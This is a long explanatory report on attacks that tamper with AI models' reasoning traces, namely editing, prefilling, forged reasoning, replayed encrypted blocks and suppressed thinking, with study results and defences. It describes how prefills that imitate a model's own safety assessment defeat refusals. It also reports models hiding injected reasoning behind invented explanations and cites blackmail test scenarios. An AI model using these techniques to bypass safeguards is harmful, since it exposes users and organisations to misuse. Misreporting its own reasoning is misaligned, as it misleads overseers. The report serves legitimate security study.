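# Tampered reasoning traces: attacks on the recorded thinking of AI models, and defences

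## What is a reasoning trace, and who can alter it?

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer, before the answer itself. The model restates the task, tries approaches, checks results and abandons paths that fail, then draws on this text to write the answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, attributes better results in mathematics, coding and long tasks to this reasoning. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run tools such as a file reader or an email program, may write new reasoning before each tool call and then act on it.

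The trace is only text, though, and it often leaves the system that produced it. It can travel to a customer's computer and back to the provider, pass through intermediaries, and end up in logs that strangers download. Someone other than the model may edit the trace or write its opening along the way. Others can imitate a trace in an ordinary document, or copy a genuine one into a conversation where it does not belong. This report calls all of these "tampered traces".

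### One text, divided by tags

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, called the context. The context contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool outputs and the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all of this as reaching the model in a single continuous stream. Only role tags, which mark whose text comes next, divide the stream.

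Suppose a company gives its staff an office agent that summarises documents and can send email. An employee asks for a summary of a supplier's contract and wants a colleague in purchasing to get a copy. By the end of the job the context looks roughly like this, from top to bottom:

| Role tag | Who wrote the text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company | Instructions: summarise documents, send email only when an employee asks |
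| User | The employee | The request for a summary and an email |
| Reasoning | The model | A note that it must open the contract first |
| Tool call | The model | A command to open the file |
| Tool result | The supplier | The full text of the contract |
| Reasoning | The model | A choice of the main terms, and a decision about whom to email |
| Tool call | The model | A command to send the email |
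| Tool result | The email program | Confirmation |
| Answer | The model | The summary, and a line about the email |

Ye and colleagues describe how a model is expected to treat the text under each tag. The user tag marks outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. The reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. The tool tag marks outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. The tags also rank the text by authority, so the company's instructions outrank the employee's message. Software inserts the tags, but only training makes the model respect them. In the office agent's context, the supplier's contract is directly above the reasoning in which the model decides what to send to whom.

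Formats for reasoning traces differ in detail. The Harmony format, which OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models, sorts their output into three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to the developer's tools and "final" for the answer. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, so anyone can also read and reproduce the format.

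### Why the trace travels

When a model calls a tool, it stops writing until it gets the result. The client, which is the software on the customer's side, runs the tool and sends the result in a new request, and the model continues. Under the common "stateless" arrangement, the provider keeps no record between requests, so the client sends the entire history each time, including the reasoning. The office agent's job takes three requests. The client sends the first and gets back some reasoning and a command to open the contract. It sends the contract in the second request and gets back more reasoning and a command to send the email. It sends the confirmation in the third and gets back the answer. By then, the client has sent the first stretch of reasoning back to the provider twice.

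Anthropic treats such a loop as a single turn and requires the client to return the reasoning complete and unmodified throughout, so that Claude can continue from where it left off. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* similarly tells developers who use the company's MiMo models that the context is incomplete without the earlier reasoning. A request that omits this reasoning gets an error.

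Models differ in whether they keep their reasoning after they have answered. Harmony-format models are meant to run without the reasoning behind finished answers, and the developers of vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, wrote a function that removes it. Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models, and its Haiku models up to version 4.5, keep only the reasoning of the turn in progress. Its newer models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn, and OpenAI made that the default with GPT-5.6. A tampered trace is therefore dropped from the older models when the next user message arrives, but it can keep influencing the newer ones for the rest of a long session.

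The simplest way to keep a trace between requests is to have the client store it as plain text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does this. The rules in its *Thinking Mode* require a client whose requests include tools to return the full reasoning text in all later requests. The returned text carries no proof of who wrote it. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can alter the trace even more freely, since it assembles the whole context itself.

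Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can instead send the client an encrypted block. Claude's block has a readable field, which holds a summary or, by default on recent models, nothing, and a "signature" field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature to recover the reasoning. If a client adds text to an empty readable field, the server ignores it. Gemini works on the same principle, and according to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 rejects a request in a tool-calling exchange if the signature is missing.

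Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, explain that this design prevents competitors from harvesting the reasoning to train their own models, prevents clients from altering it, and means the provider need not store it. Encryption prevented changes to a block, but in early July 2026 the same researchers could still take a block from one session and have the provider accept it in another, under another account and often with another of its models. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* now describes how the company's newest models tie a block to everything before it in the conversation, and OpenAI has a comparable check from GPT-6.2 onwards.

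The provider can also store the trace itself. A client of OpenAI then sends only the identifier of the previous response, and Google's guide to Gemini's thinking describes a similar mode in which the server manages all the reasoning blocks. This leaves the client with no trace to edit or take elsewhere. But the provider needs more storage and a more complex system, and the approach does not suit every customer. Organisations that have OpenAI retain none of their data get encrypted blocks instead. Storing the trace also does not protect against text that merely sounds like reasoning and reaches the model inside a document such as a contract.

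### Six positions

How much damage an attacker can do depends on the access their position gives them. The table assumes that the attacker uses only this access and has not broken into any system.

| Position | Can read | Can write | Can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user of an application | The answer, sometimes a summary of the trace | The user message | Nothing |
| Author of a document the agent reads | Nothing, unless the agent sends it out | The document, which arrives as a tool result | Nothing |
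| Holder of the API request | The whole request and response; the trace only if it is plain text | Instructions, messages, tool results and plain-text traces; the start of the reasoning where the provider allows it | Encrypted blocks, as far as the provider's checks permit |
| Relay | All the traffic it forwards, including plain-text traces | The same parts as the holder of the request | Blocks from any customer's traffic, as far as the checks permit |
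| Another agent | Whatever the pipeline passes to it | Its own messages, and its trace if the pipeline forwards traces | Blocks that the pipeline gives it |
| Publisher of a session log | The log, except what encrypted blocks hide | Any plain text in the log | Blocks from other sessions, placed in the log |

The end user and the author of a document never edit the real trace. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested attacks from both positions. In the first test, they put 150 fictional customer records in a model's instructions, along with rules against disclosing them. The attacker could write only the user message, which contained invented reasoning followed by a request for the data. In the second, they gave an agent a business document to summarise, with invented reasoning hidden inside it. The attacker could not talk to the agent or change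 its instructions or software. This setting closely resembles that of the office agent, whose supplier wants a confidential file to reach an outside address.

Such an attacker can still prepare if they know which model the agent runs on, as Illendula and colleagues assumed. Their targets were open-weight models, so the attacker could run a copy, collect its reasoning on the same malicious task and put that text into the document. The researchers therefore advise organisations not to advertise which models they use. I think this would at most delay an attacker if the model is popular enough to guess.

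Whoever controls the API request, the message a program sends to call the model, can alter far more. This may be the developer of an application or anyone with an account, and Panfilov and colleagues stress that their attacks needed no inside access to a provider. An employee who types into the office agent's chat window writes only the user message, but could write every part of a request made through their own API account.

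A relay forwards requests and responses between an application and a model provider. Companies use relays to reach many models through one service. One such service, Poixe, openly deletes reasoning items and encrypted content from its customers' requests to OpenAI's models. It does so for a harmless reason. Successive requests may go out under different organisations' accounts, and OpenAI rejects encrypted content that belongs to another organisation. Poixe warns that the deletion may make agents lose track of what they were doing or keep revising their plans. But a relay that can delete a trace can also rewrite one that is in plain text. The provider's own protections also do not always apply to requests sent through a relay. According to OpenRouter, a larger relay service, whether Claude Fable 5.1's tie between reasoning and conversation is enforced depends on which provider handles the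 request.

An attacker can act through another agent when one model's output is the next model's input. The office agent might receive its documents from a second agent that searches the web, and a hostile page that misleads the second agent can then influence the office agent through the second agent's output. That output usually arrives under a user or tool tag, but it may arrive under the reasoning tag if the pipeline copies plain-text traces from agent to agent.

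People who publish session logs can also alter the traces in them. Long agent runs are expensive, so people sometimes resume a run that someone else has put online, and anything the publisher planted in it becomes part of their agent's history. Such logs are easy to find. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions that still contained encrypted reasoning. A plain-text log can be reused in any account, but on four of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, an encrypted block now works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Anthropic presents this limit partly as protection for people whose transcripts leak.

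### Edit, prefill, forgery and replay

Editing a trace means changing reasoning that the model wrote, by rewriting, inserting or deleting text. If the office agent's traces are in plain text, a relay could change the recipient in the note about emailing a colleague before the next request. The model would then read the altered note as its own earlier decision. Papers on this form of tampering often describe corrupted rationales or answers inserted in advance.

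A prefill is text that the attacker places at the start of the model's reasoning or answer, for the model to continue. Panfilov and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a short opening taken from Claude's reasoning. K3 wrote the rest of its reasoning and its answer freely, and both moved towards Claude's style. Some providers at least partly block prefills. Anthropic, for example, returns an error if a client tries to prefill the final reply of Claude 4.6 or a later model.

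An attacker can forge reasoning without access to the trace, by writing text that imitates a model's reasoning and putting it in a user message, a document or a tool result. This is a kind of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model has to process. An ordinary injection in the supplier's contract would tell the agent to send a file, whereas forged reasoning would read like the agent's own thought that the employee has already approved the transfer. Ye and colleagues call this CoT Forgery and attribute its success to "role confusion", meaning that models judge whose text they are reading by its style. Illendula and colleagues prefer "thought injection", the earliest name they could find, and list "foot-in-the-door" attacks and "role hierarchy abuse" as related work.

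In a replay, the attacker sends back a genuine block unmodified, but in a different place, conversation or account, or to a different model. Panfilov and colleagues distinguish current-turn injection, where the model continues directly from the transplanted reasoning, from past-turn injection, where the block sits in an earlier turn and matters only if the model keeps old reasoning. They also use the term "thought injection", so it means forged text in one paper and a genuine encrypted block in the other. An attacker can ask a model to think about a malicious instruction, save the resulting block and plant it in a log for someone else to resume. A test for alterations would not detect this, because the model wrote every word of the block.

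Two other attacks are also called "chain-of-thought hijacking", but neither involves tampering in this sense, because the model writes the whole trace itself. In the first, which *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the attacker trains a backdoor into an add-on to the model's weights, and a trigger phrase then makes the model write the reasoning the attacker wants. In the second, a prompt sets the model a long, harmless puzzle before a harmful request to weaken the model's caution.

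## How much does an altered trace change the model's answer?

An altered trace can change the answer in nine runs out of ten or in almost none, depending on the edit, the model and the task. Researchers measure this by keeping the question the same, changing the trace, letting the model continue from the changed text, and comparing its answers with those it gives when the trace is unaltered.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the procedure for another purpose, to test whether a model's reasoning produced its answer or only justified an answer it had already reached. They replaced one sentence of a trace with a mistaken version, had the same model write the rest, and counted how often the final answer changed.

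### Measuring the effect

A model picks its words partly at random, so a single altered run proves little. Researchers therefore repeat the question many times with and without the edit. The effect of the edit on a particular answer is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(answer | question, altered trace) − P(answer | question, unaltered trace)

Suppose a model compares two suppliers 100 times and recommends the first one 90 times. Someone then inserts a false remark about delivery costs into the trace, and the model recommends the first supplier in 35 of 100 runs. The effect is 35% − 90% = −55 percentage points. With 100 runs on each side, the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shift. Some papers instead divide the second rate by the first, which gives 0.39 here. A ratio of 1 would mean the edit had no effect.

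Many of these experiments use only questions that the model answers correctly when its trace is unaltered, so a wrong answer after an edit probably comes from the edit. But the results then cover only questions well within the model's ability, and an edit may do more damage on harder ones.

### A planted decision

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They wrote 50 requests for a list of five, each chosen so that one entry was almost certain to appear, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

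The researchers then added a first-person "hint" to the reasoning section, with an instruction to leave that entry out and a reason for doing so. "Plausible" hints contained a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. "Extreme" hints contained statements of hatred for humans. Each model answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for a total of 45,000 lists. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the entry out, and the last two columns show how often the models acknowledged the hint.

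| Model | Entry kept, no hint | Entry kept, extreme hint | Entry kept, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The effects range from −56 to −93 points. In a smaller test with lists of three and eight entries, the hints still cut the entry's appearances by roughly half or more. DeepSeek-R1 followed the hints less often than the Qwen models did, and its results varied widely from one request to the next. It followed the extreme hints more often than the plausible ones, but this may have little to do with their hateful content, because they were also worded more forcefully, with capital letters and a repeated command.

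These effects are probably close to the largest that a short edit can produce. There is no correct list of great scientists that the model could check the hint against, and the hint contained a finished decision that the model only had to carry out.

The hint also worked when it was outside the trace. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues put the same text into the user's message, the operator's instructions or the reasoning section, and each time the model left Abraham Lincoln out of a list of important presidents. The model's reasoning described the decision differently depending on where the text was. It treated the text in the user's message as the user's wish, and the text in the operator's instructions as something from "the assistant's think section". The model continued the text as its own decision only when it was in the reasoning section.

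### Asking the model why

Hao and colleagues asked their follow-up question 30,000 times, half of them after extreme hints. After those hints, the models failed to acknowledge the injected reasoning over 90% of the time. They usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. After plausible hints, they acknowledged the influence about 40% of the time on average.

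An answer counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the hint's reason as the model's own. This definition is strict, so the reported rates are lower bounds. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500 answers.

It is less clear which lists the researchers asked follow-up questions about. According to the paper's description of the method, they asked only when the model had omitted the entry, but 30,000 is the number of all lists written with a hint, including those that kept the entry. If they did ask about every list, some questions wrongly assumed an omission. Excluding the lists that kept the entry would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for extreme hints only from 5% to about 7%, but its rate for plausible hints could rise from 35% to as much as 63%. The finding about extreme hints is therefore more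 robust.

Forgetting does not explain the missing acknowledgements, at least in the two conversations that Hao and colleagues print in full, because the injected text was still in the context. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1's new reasoning referred back to that text, included the sentence "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and then outlined a substitute explanation. However, the operator's instructions in both conversations described the reasoning section as private and hidden from the user unless the model gave permission, so some of the concealment may have been obedience to those instructions.

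Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave its explanations. The highest correlations they found among the 50 entries were 0.56 with a pattern associated with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, and 0.41 with one associated with dishonesty. Because these are the highest values, they are weak evidence about the typical case.

Suppose a relay changed the recipient in the office agent's notes, and the agent sent the contract to that address. If an employee later asks why, the agent may well invent a business reason.

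### One wrong digit at the end

Models accept planted results even in arithmetic, where they can check the answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly answered 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers then changed one digit of the result at the end of its trace, making it one million too large, and gave the model the question again with this "previous thought".

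DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication. Its running total was correct until the last step, where it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. It wrote the planted number instead of the correct sum.

Models tended to spend less effort when given a finished trace. In one multiplication, OpenAI's o3-mini took 18 seconds without the altered trace. With it, the model took 6 seconds and repeated the planted digits in its answer. Models corrected the result more often when Cui and colleagues altered more digits, up to six. The researchers suspect that the size of the numerical discrepancy matters more than the number of digits altered.

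They scored each answer from 0.5, meaning that it contained none of the planted digits, to 1, meaning that it contained all of them. On word problems with a single altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Doubao all scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Warnings had mixed results:

- A statement that the earlier thinking was wrong, with an instruction to ignore it, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.83. It made no difference to Kimi and Doubao, and o3-mini's score rose to 0.75.
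- A similar statement at the start of the model's own answer brought DeepSeek-R1 down to 0.50 on the word problems. On multiplication its score rose to 1.08, above the normal maximum, because it got further digits wrong.

The study used only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 returned no answer on three of them, a fault that also occurred when the researchers gave it an unaltered trace. They pasted the trace into the user's message and labelled it as the model's previous thought, so strictly speaking they tested forged reasoning. The multiplication shows that a model can have every correct step in front of it and still copy a wrong result, but the study is too small to show how often this happens.

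### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A model may recognise that a piece of reasoning is useless and still be unable to recover from it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately, using four kinds of unhelpful thought: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly different question, and an attempt at the right question that ended in a wrong answer.

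Researchers tested recognition by showing the model a question and a thought and asking whether the thought was useful. Five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) did well, and the larger ones were almost perfect at spotting unrelated reasoning. The models had serious trouble only with wrong attempts, because they had to check the work to find the mistake.

To test whether the model could recover, Yang and colleagues placed the same thoughts at the start of its own reasoning and let it continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original value. When the unrelated thought was cut to a tenth of its full length, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern.

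The researchers read 30 failures of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. In 28, it carried on with the unrelated problem. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked its work on the wrong problem instead of returning to the original question. Adding an instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, especially after wrong attempts, but even then accuracy reached at most about half of its normal level.

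All this describes how models behave when nobody has warned them about tampering. When researchers ask models directly whether their reasoning was altered, detection rates are modest, according to *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026).

In a larger experiment the following year, models recovered almost perfectly from altered traces in most cases, a much more reassuring result. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started with correct traces written by nine open-weight models. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered the last step before the cut, and let the same model continue eight times. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated trace. Early edits did more harm than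 late ones, and the smallest model did worst.

The two studies share some models, so the difference must come largely from the set-up. Yang and colleagues gave the model only a false start. In the later study, only one step was bad, and the model usually had a stretch of its own correct work to return to. The later study also scored more leniently. It counted a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations were right, so an edit that spoiled three of them would not lower the score.

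In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) kept part of the model's own trace but followed it with a longer distraction, the first fifth of its reasoning about another question. The average success rate fell to 74.9% on mathematics problems that all 15 models normally solved every time. QwQ-32B succeeded about 80% of the time, whereas it nearly always recovered in the study by von Recum and colleagues, so the length of the inserted passage seems to matter a good deal.

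Scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Li and Goyal attribute part of the difference to training. A student model distilled from a teacher that recovers badly also recovers badly, even if it was trained only on the teacher's correct traces. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, improved recovery substantially.

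### How models recover, and what it costs

In the traces that von Recum and colleagues examined, recovery often began with doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed reasoning, but the share jumped right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an early edit raised the success rate on logic problems by about 20 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening, and by about 3 points or less for other kinds of edit.

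The most consistently harmful edit was a paraphrase that introduced no errors, so a search for false statements would not detect it. The researchers had another model reword the trace up to the cut while keeping its meaning. The paraphrase removed many of the hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style. Their share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about half the normal level, most models wrote much less, and they made more mistakes.

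Recovery also takes time and money. Inserting a paragraph of irrelevant text more than tripled the length of the remaining trace on average, although a few models with extreme increases account for much of that average. A customer who looks only at the final answers would miss the added time and expense.

### Which mistakes get corrected

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared five kinds of edits to solutions of school-level word problems. They gave 13 models the first steps of a correct solution, either unchanged or altered, and asked for the rest. Each model did 100 problems for each kind of edit.

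| Edit to the partial solution | Average fall in accuracy | Largest fall for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 8 | 18 points | 58 points |
| A result converted into other units | 9 points | 33 points |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 3 points | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 2 points | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | Under 1 point | 6 points |

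Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which the averages don't show. False calculations reduced Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and GPT-5.2's from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Given a trace containing 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar mistake a typo and recalculated.

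The figures for units probably overstate the harm. Many of the questions did not specify a unit, so an answer in seconds might be correct even though the answer key used minutes. The partial solutions also came from the dataset, and a model may correct those more readily than its own work. Even so, the strong models in this test, which are now about a year old, could correct simple arithmetic errors that a weak model would carry into its answer. This does not show that they would resist a planted preference like those Hao and colleagues used, which gave the model nothing to recalculate.

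### The objection that models ignore their traces

Much evidence suggests that traces are unreliable accounts of how a model reached its answer. A model may use a hint in the question without mentioning it in the trace, or give the same answer whatever the trace contains. This leads to the objection that if the trace doesn't affect the answer, tampering with it should be harmless.

For some tasks this is roughly true. A model that can answer a question without reasoning depends little on its trace, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which tracks the effects of injected errors, links a trace's influence to the task's difficulty. The position of the altered step also matters. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes tests that corrupt steps at different points and delete everything after them, to find where a trace has most influence.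 *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of a trace's length, beyond which corrupting a step no longer affects the answer. In the multiplication example, the planted product was at the very end of the trace and still had an effect, but the model was starting afresh with the whole trace as input, and the final number was easy to copy.

Correct reasoning can also have little effect. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that the models could rarely or never solve alone. With this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems common to all ten.

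Edits also fail when the inserted text is unlike what the model would write at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used test scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, and inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, or took from another model or another context, often changed the model's immediate plan but barely changed its final decision, so the model must frequently have reverted to its earlier plan. The researchers also had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour entirely.

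This seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' results, since their hints were handwritten too. The results probably differ because Hao and colleagues' hints stated a decision about a trivial matter before the model had written its list, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted mild reservations into traces that were already leading towards blackmail.

Deleting text can be just as ineffective, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

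An incomplete trace can still steer a model's answer, so incompleteness is not a general defence against tampering. Macar and colleagues gave 40 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, each with a hint that favoured a wrong option, and selected traces that reached this option without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of each trace into a new conversation that asked the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the wrong option. The rise was usually gradual and not due to any single sentence.

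## What can someone do who controls the API request?

Someone who controls the API request can write the start of the model's answer or reasoning, add fake model turns to the conversation, and make some models skip their thinking. They already write the instructions and messages, so these methods are useful mainly when the model would otherwise refuse. Most studies therefore measure how often a model gives dangerous help.

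### Beginning the model's turn

The context normally ends with a tag that opens the model's turn. The model then generates one token at a time and keeps no separate record of which tokens it chose. If a client adds text after the tag, the model continues from it much as it would from text it had generated itself.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, express the difference as a change in what the model's first choice depends on:

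without a prefill: P(first token | request)

with a prefill: P(first new token | request, prefill)

If the developer of the office agent starts the agent's answer with the heading "Payment terms", the model will almost certainly write about payment terms, because text nearly always matches its heading. A prefill that agrees to a harmful request has the same effect. Text that begins with agreement seldom turns into a refusal, so the model tends to continue as if it had already agreed.

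### Why refusals give way

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and models usually do so in their first few words. The chance of a harmful answer is then roughly the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful answer | agreeing opening)

Suppose a model opens with agreement once in 100 attempts and goes on to help in 90% of those cases. The request then succeeds 0.9% of the time. If a prefill supplies the opening agreement, the request succeeds 90% of the time. Training that only made the model agree less often would lower the success rate without a prefill, but not the rate with one.

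Struppek and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. Qi and colleagues explained why in 2024, according to a 2026 article by Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro. Qi's group found that safety training was concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, and called for alignment to extend beyond them.

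The attack needs very little skill. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three easily written prefills on each request. At least one of them worked on 22% of requests to Gemma-7B, 90% to Llama-3.1-8B and 99% to Qwen3-8B, all small open-weight models. On one of these models, the success rate was 82 percentage points higher than that of an automated search for text that defeats refusals. Developers can train a model to refuse even when its reply begins by agreeing, as *INSEP* (2026) does with a pool of 86 such openings.

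### Twenty-three kinds of opening

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI ran the largest study of prefills so far. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, mainly on ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared 115 prefills for each request, with five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening. A copy of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with its tendency to refuse removed wrote most of them.

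Two other models graded the responses without seeing the prefills. One rated from 0 to 5 how much a response would help someone do harm, and the other judged only whether it was harmful. A response counted as a success if the first grader gave it at least 4 and the second called it harmful. For each model, the "best-attack" rate is the share of requests on which the most effective kind of prefill worked in at least one of its five versions. The "any-attack" rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked.

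For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once on 83% of the requests, so a prefill could add little. Most of the other large recent models gave harmful help on far fewer requests. With prefills, the best-attack rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The any-attack rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and the lowest was 75%, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

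The wording of the opening mattered a lot. Averaged over six of the large models, a generic expression of agreement worked on 20% of requests, and one that named the topic of the request worked on 47%. The three most effective kinds, which imitated authoritative material or a text already in progress, each worked on 67% to 74% of requests on average. Openings that scrambled the text worked poorly. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and in one Qwen family they were more vulnerable.

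These rates depend on automated graders. Struppek and colleagues found a few grading mistakes when they inspected responses by hand, but not enough to affect the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful information was correct. The requests mostly called for general knowledge, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who needs help with a difficult technical problem.

### Prefills in the reasoning

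An attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the answer of a reasoning model. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. When the attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking or the Qwen3 models, the harmful content usually appeared almost entirely in the trace, and the model then often refused in its answer. They counted these cases as successes because the traces contained well-organised instructions or working code. This is reasonable for open-weight models, since whoever runs one can read everything it writes, but an application that hid the trace would show its user only the refusal.

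OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much harder to influence through its reasoning. The 115 prefills together succeeded on only 25% of the requests. The model usually wrote a brief explanation of why the request was not allowed, then refused. But when the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the start of the answer instead, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose to at least 99%. The model's refusals evidently depended on its reasoning, and it had little other protection.

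The researchers also wrote an opening specifically for gpt-oss. The model begins its reasoning on borderline requests with a short safety assessment, so they imitated one that approved the request. This single opening worked on 92% of the requests, and the responses averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose openings. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the best general-purpose opening succeeded about 32% of the time. Imitating the model's own deliberation raised the success rate to 55%, and cutting the reasoning short after the imitation raised it to 84%.

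This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that inserted sentences changed a model's decision far more when the model itself could have written them. It also means that a low success rate for standard openings is only limited reassurance. Struppek and colleagues wrote their openings without much effort, and an attacker targeting a particular model can do the same.

### Making a model skip its thinking

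Reasoning models use special tokens, called delimiters, to mark where their thinking begins and ends. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested how a model responds when both delimiters are already in place with nothing between them. They changed the template that software uses to assemble the context so that it added this empty thinking section after every question.

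They tested seven open-weight models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The models skipped their thinking on 90% to 100% of the problems. Their responses became about 80% shorter, and their accuracy fell by a similar proportion, so a model that had solved half the problems would now solve about a tenth. On a much easier question, counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", one model normally used over 300 tokens and answered correctly. With the empty section, it used just over ten tokens and wrongly answered two.

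The damage is greatest on tasks that need the reasoning. gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. When Struppek and colleagues emptied its reasoning and added one of their general-purpose openings, its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 points with almost all of the openings. It fell by only 5 points with the imitated safety assessment, which left the reasoning in place. An attacker who wants a difficult problem solved would therefore have to leave the reasoning intact, though suppressing it loses little when the attacker wants a fact the model can recall.

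Someone who can write only the user's message cannot change the template. Zhu and colleagues therefore searched for strings of text that would make the model write the empty thinking section itself. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, these strings worked on 86% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model. However, the search required access to the model's weights and produced a separate string for each problem, which is a lot of work for an attacker who only wants to make the answers worse.

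Some later models resist the simpler method. When Struppek and colleagues inserted an end-of-thinking delimiter into the context of Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next, both models mostly ignored it and reasoned anyway. The weakness therefore depends on how a model is trained and is not inherent in using delimiters.

Stopping the thinking also has legitimate uses. Zhu and colleagues built a monitor that reads the trace as the model writes it and inserts the closing delimiter when further thinking would be redundant or unsafe. The monitor reduced costs while preserving answer quality, and made the models safer when given harmful requests. Providers have also offered an official setting to turn thinking off. Claude Opus 5 accepts this setting except at its highest effort levels, but Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a client tries to use it, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

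### Turns that the model never took

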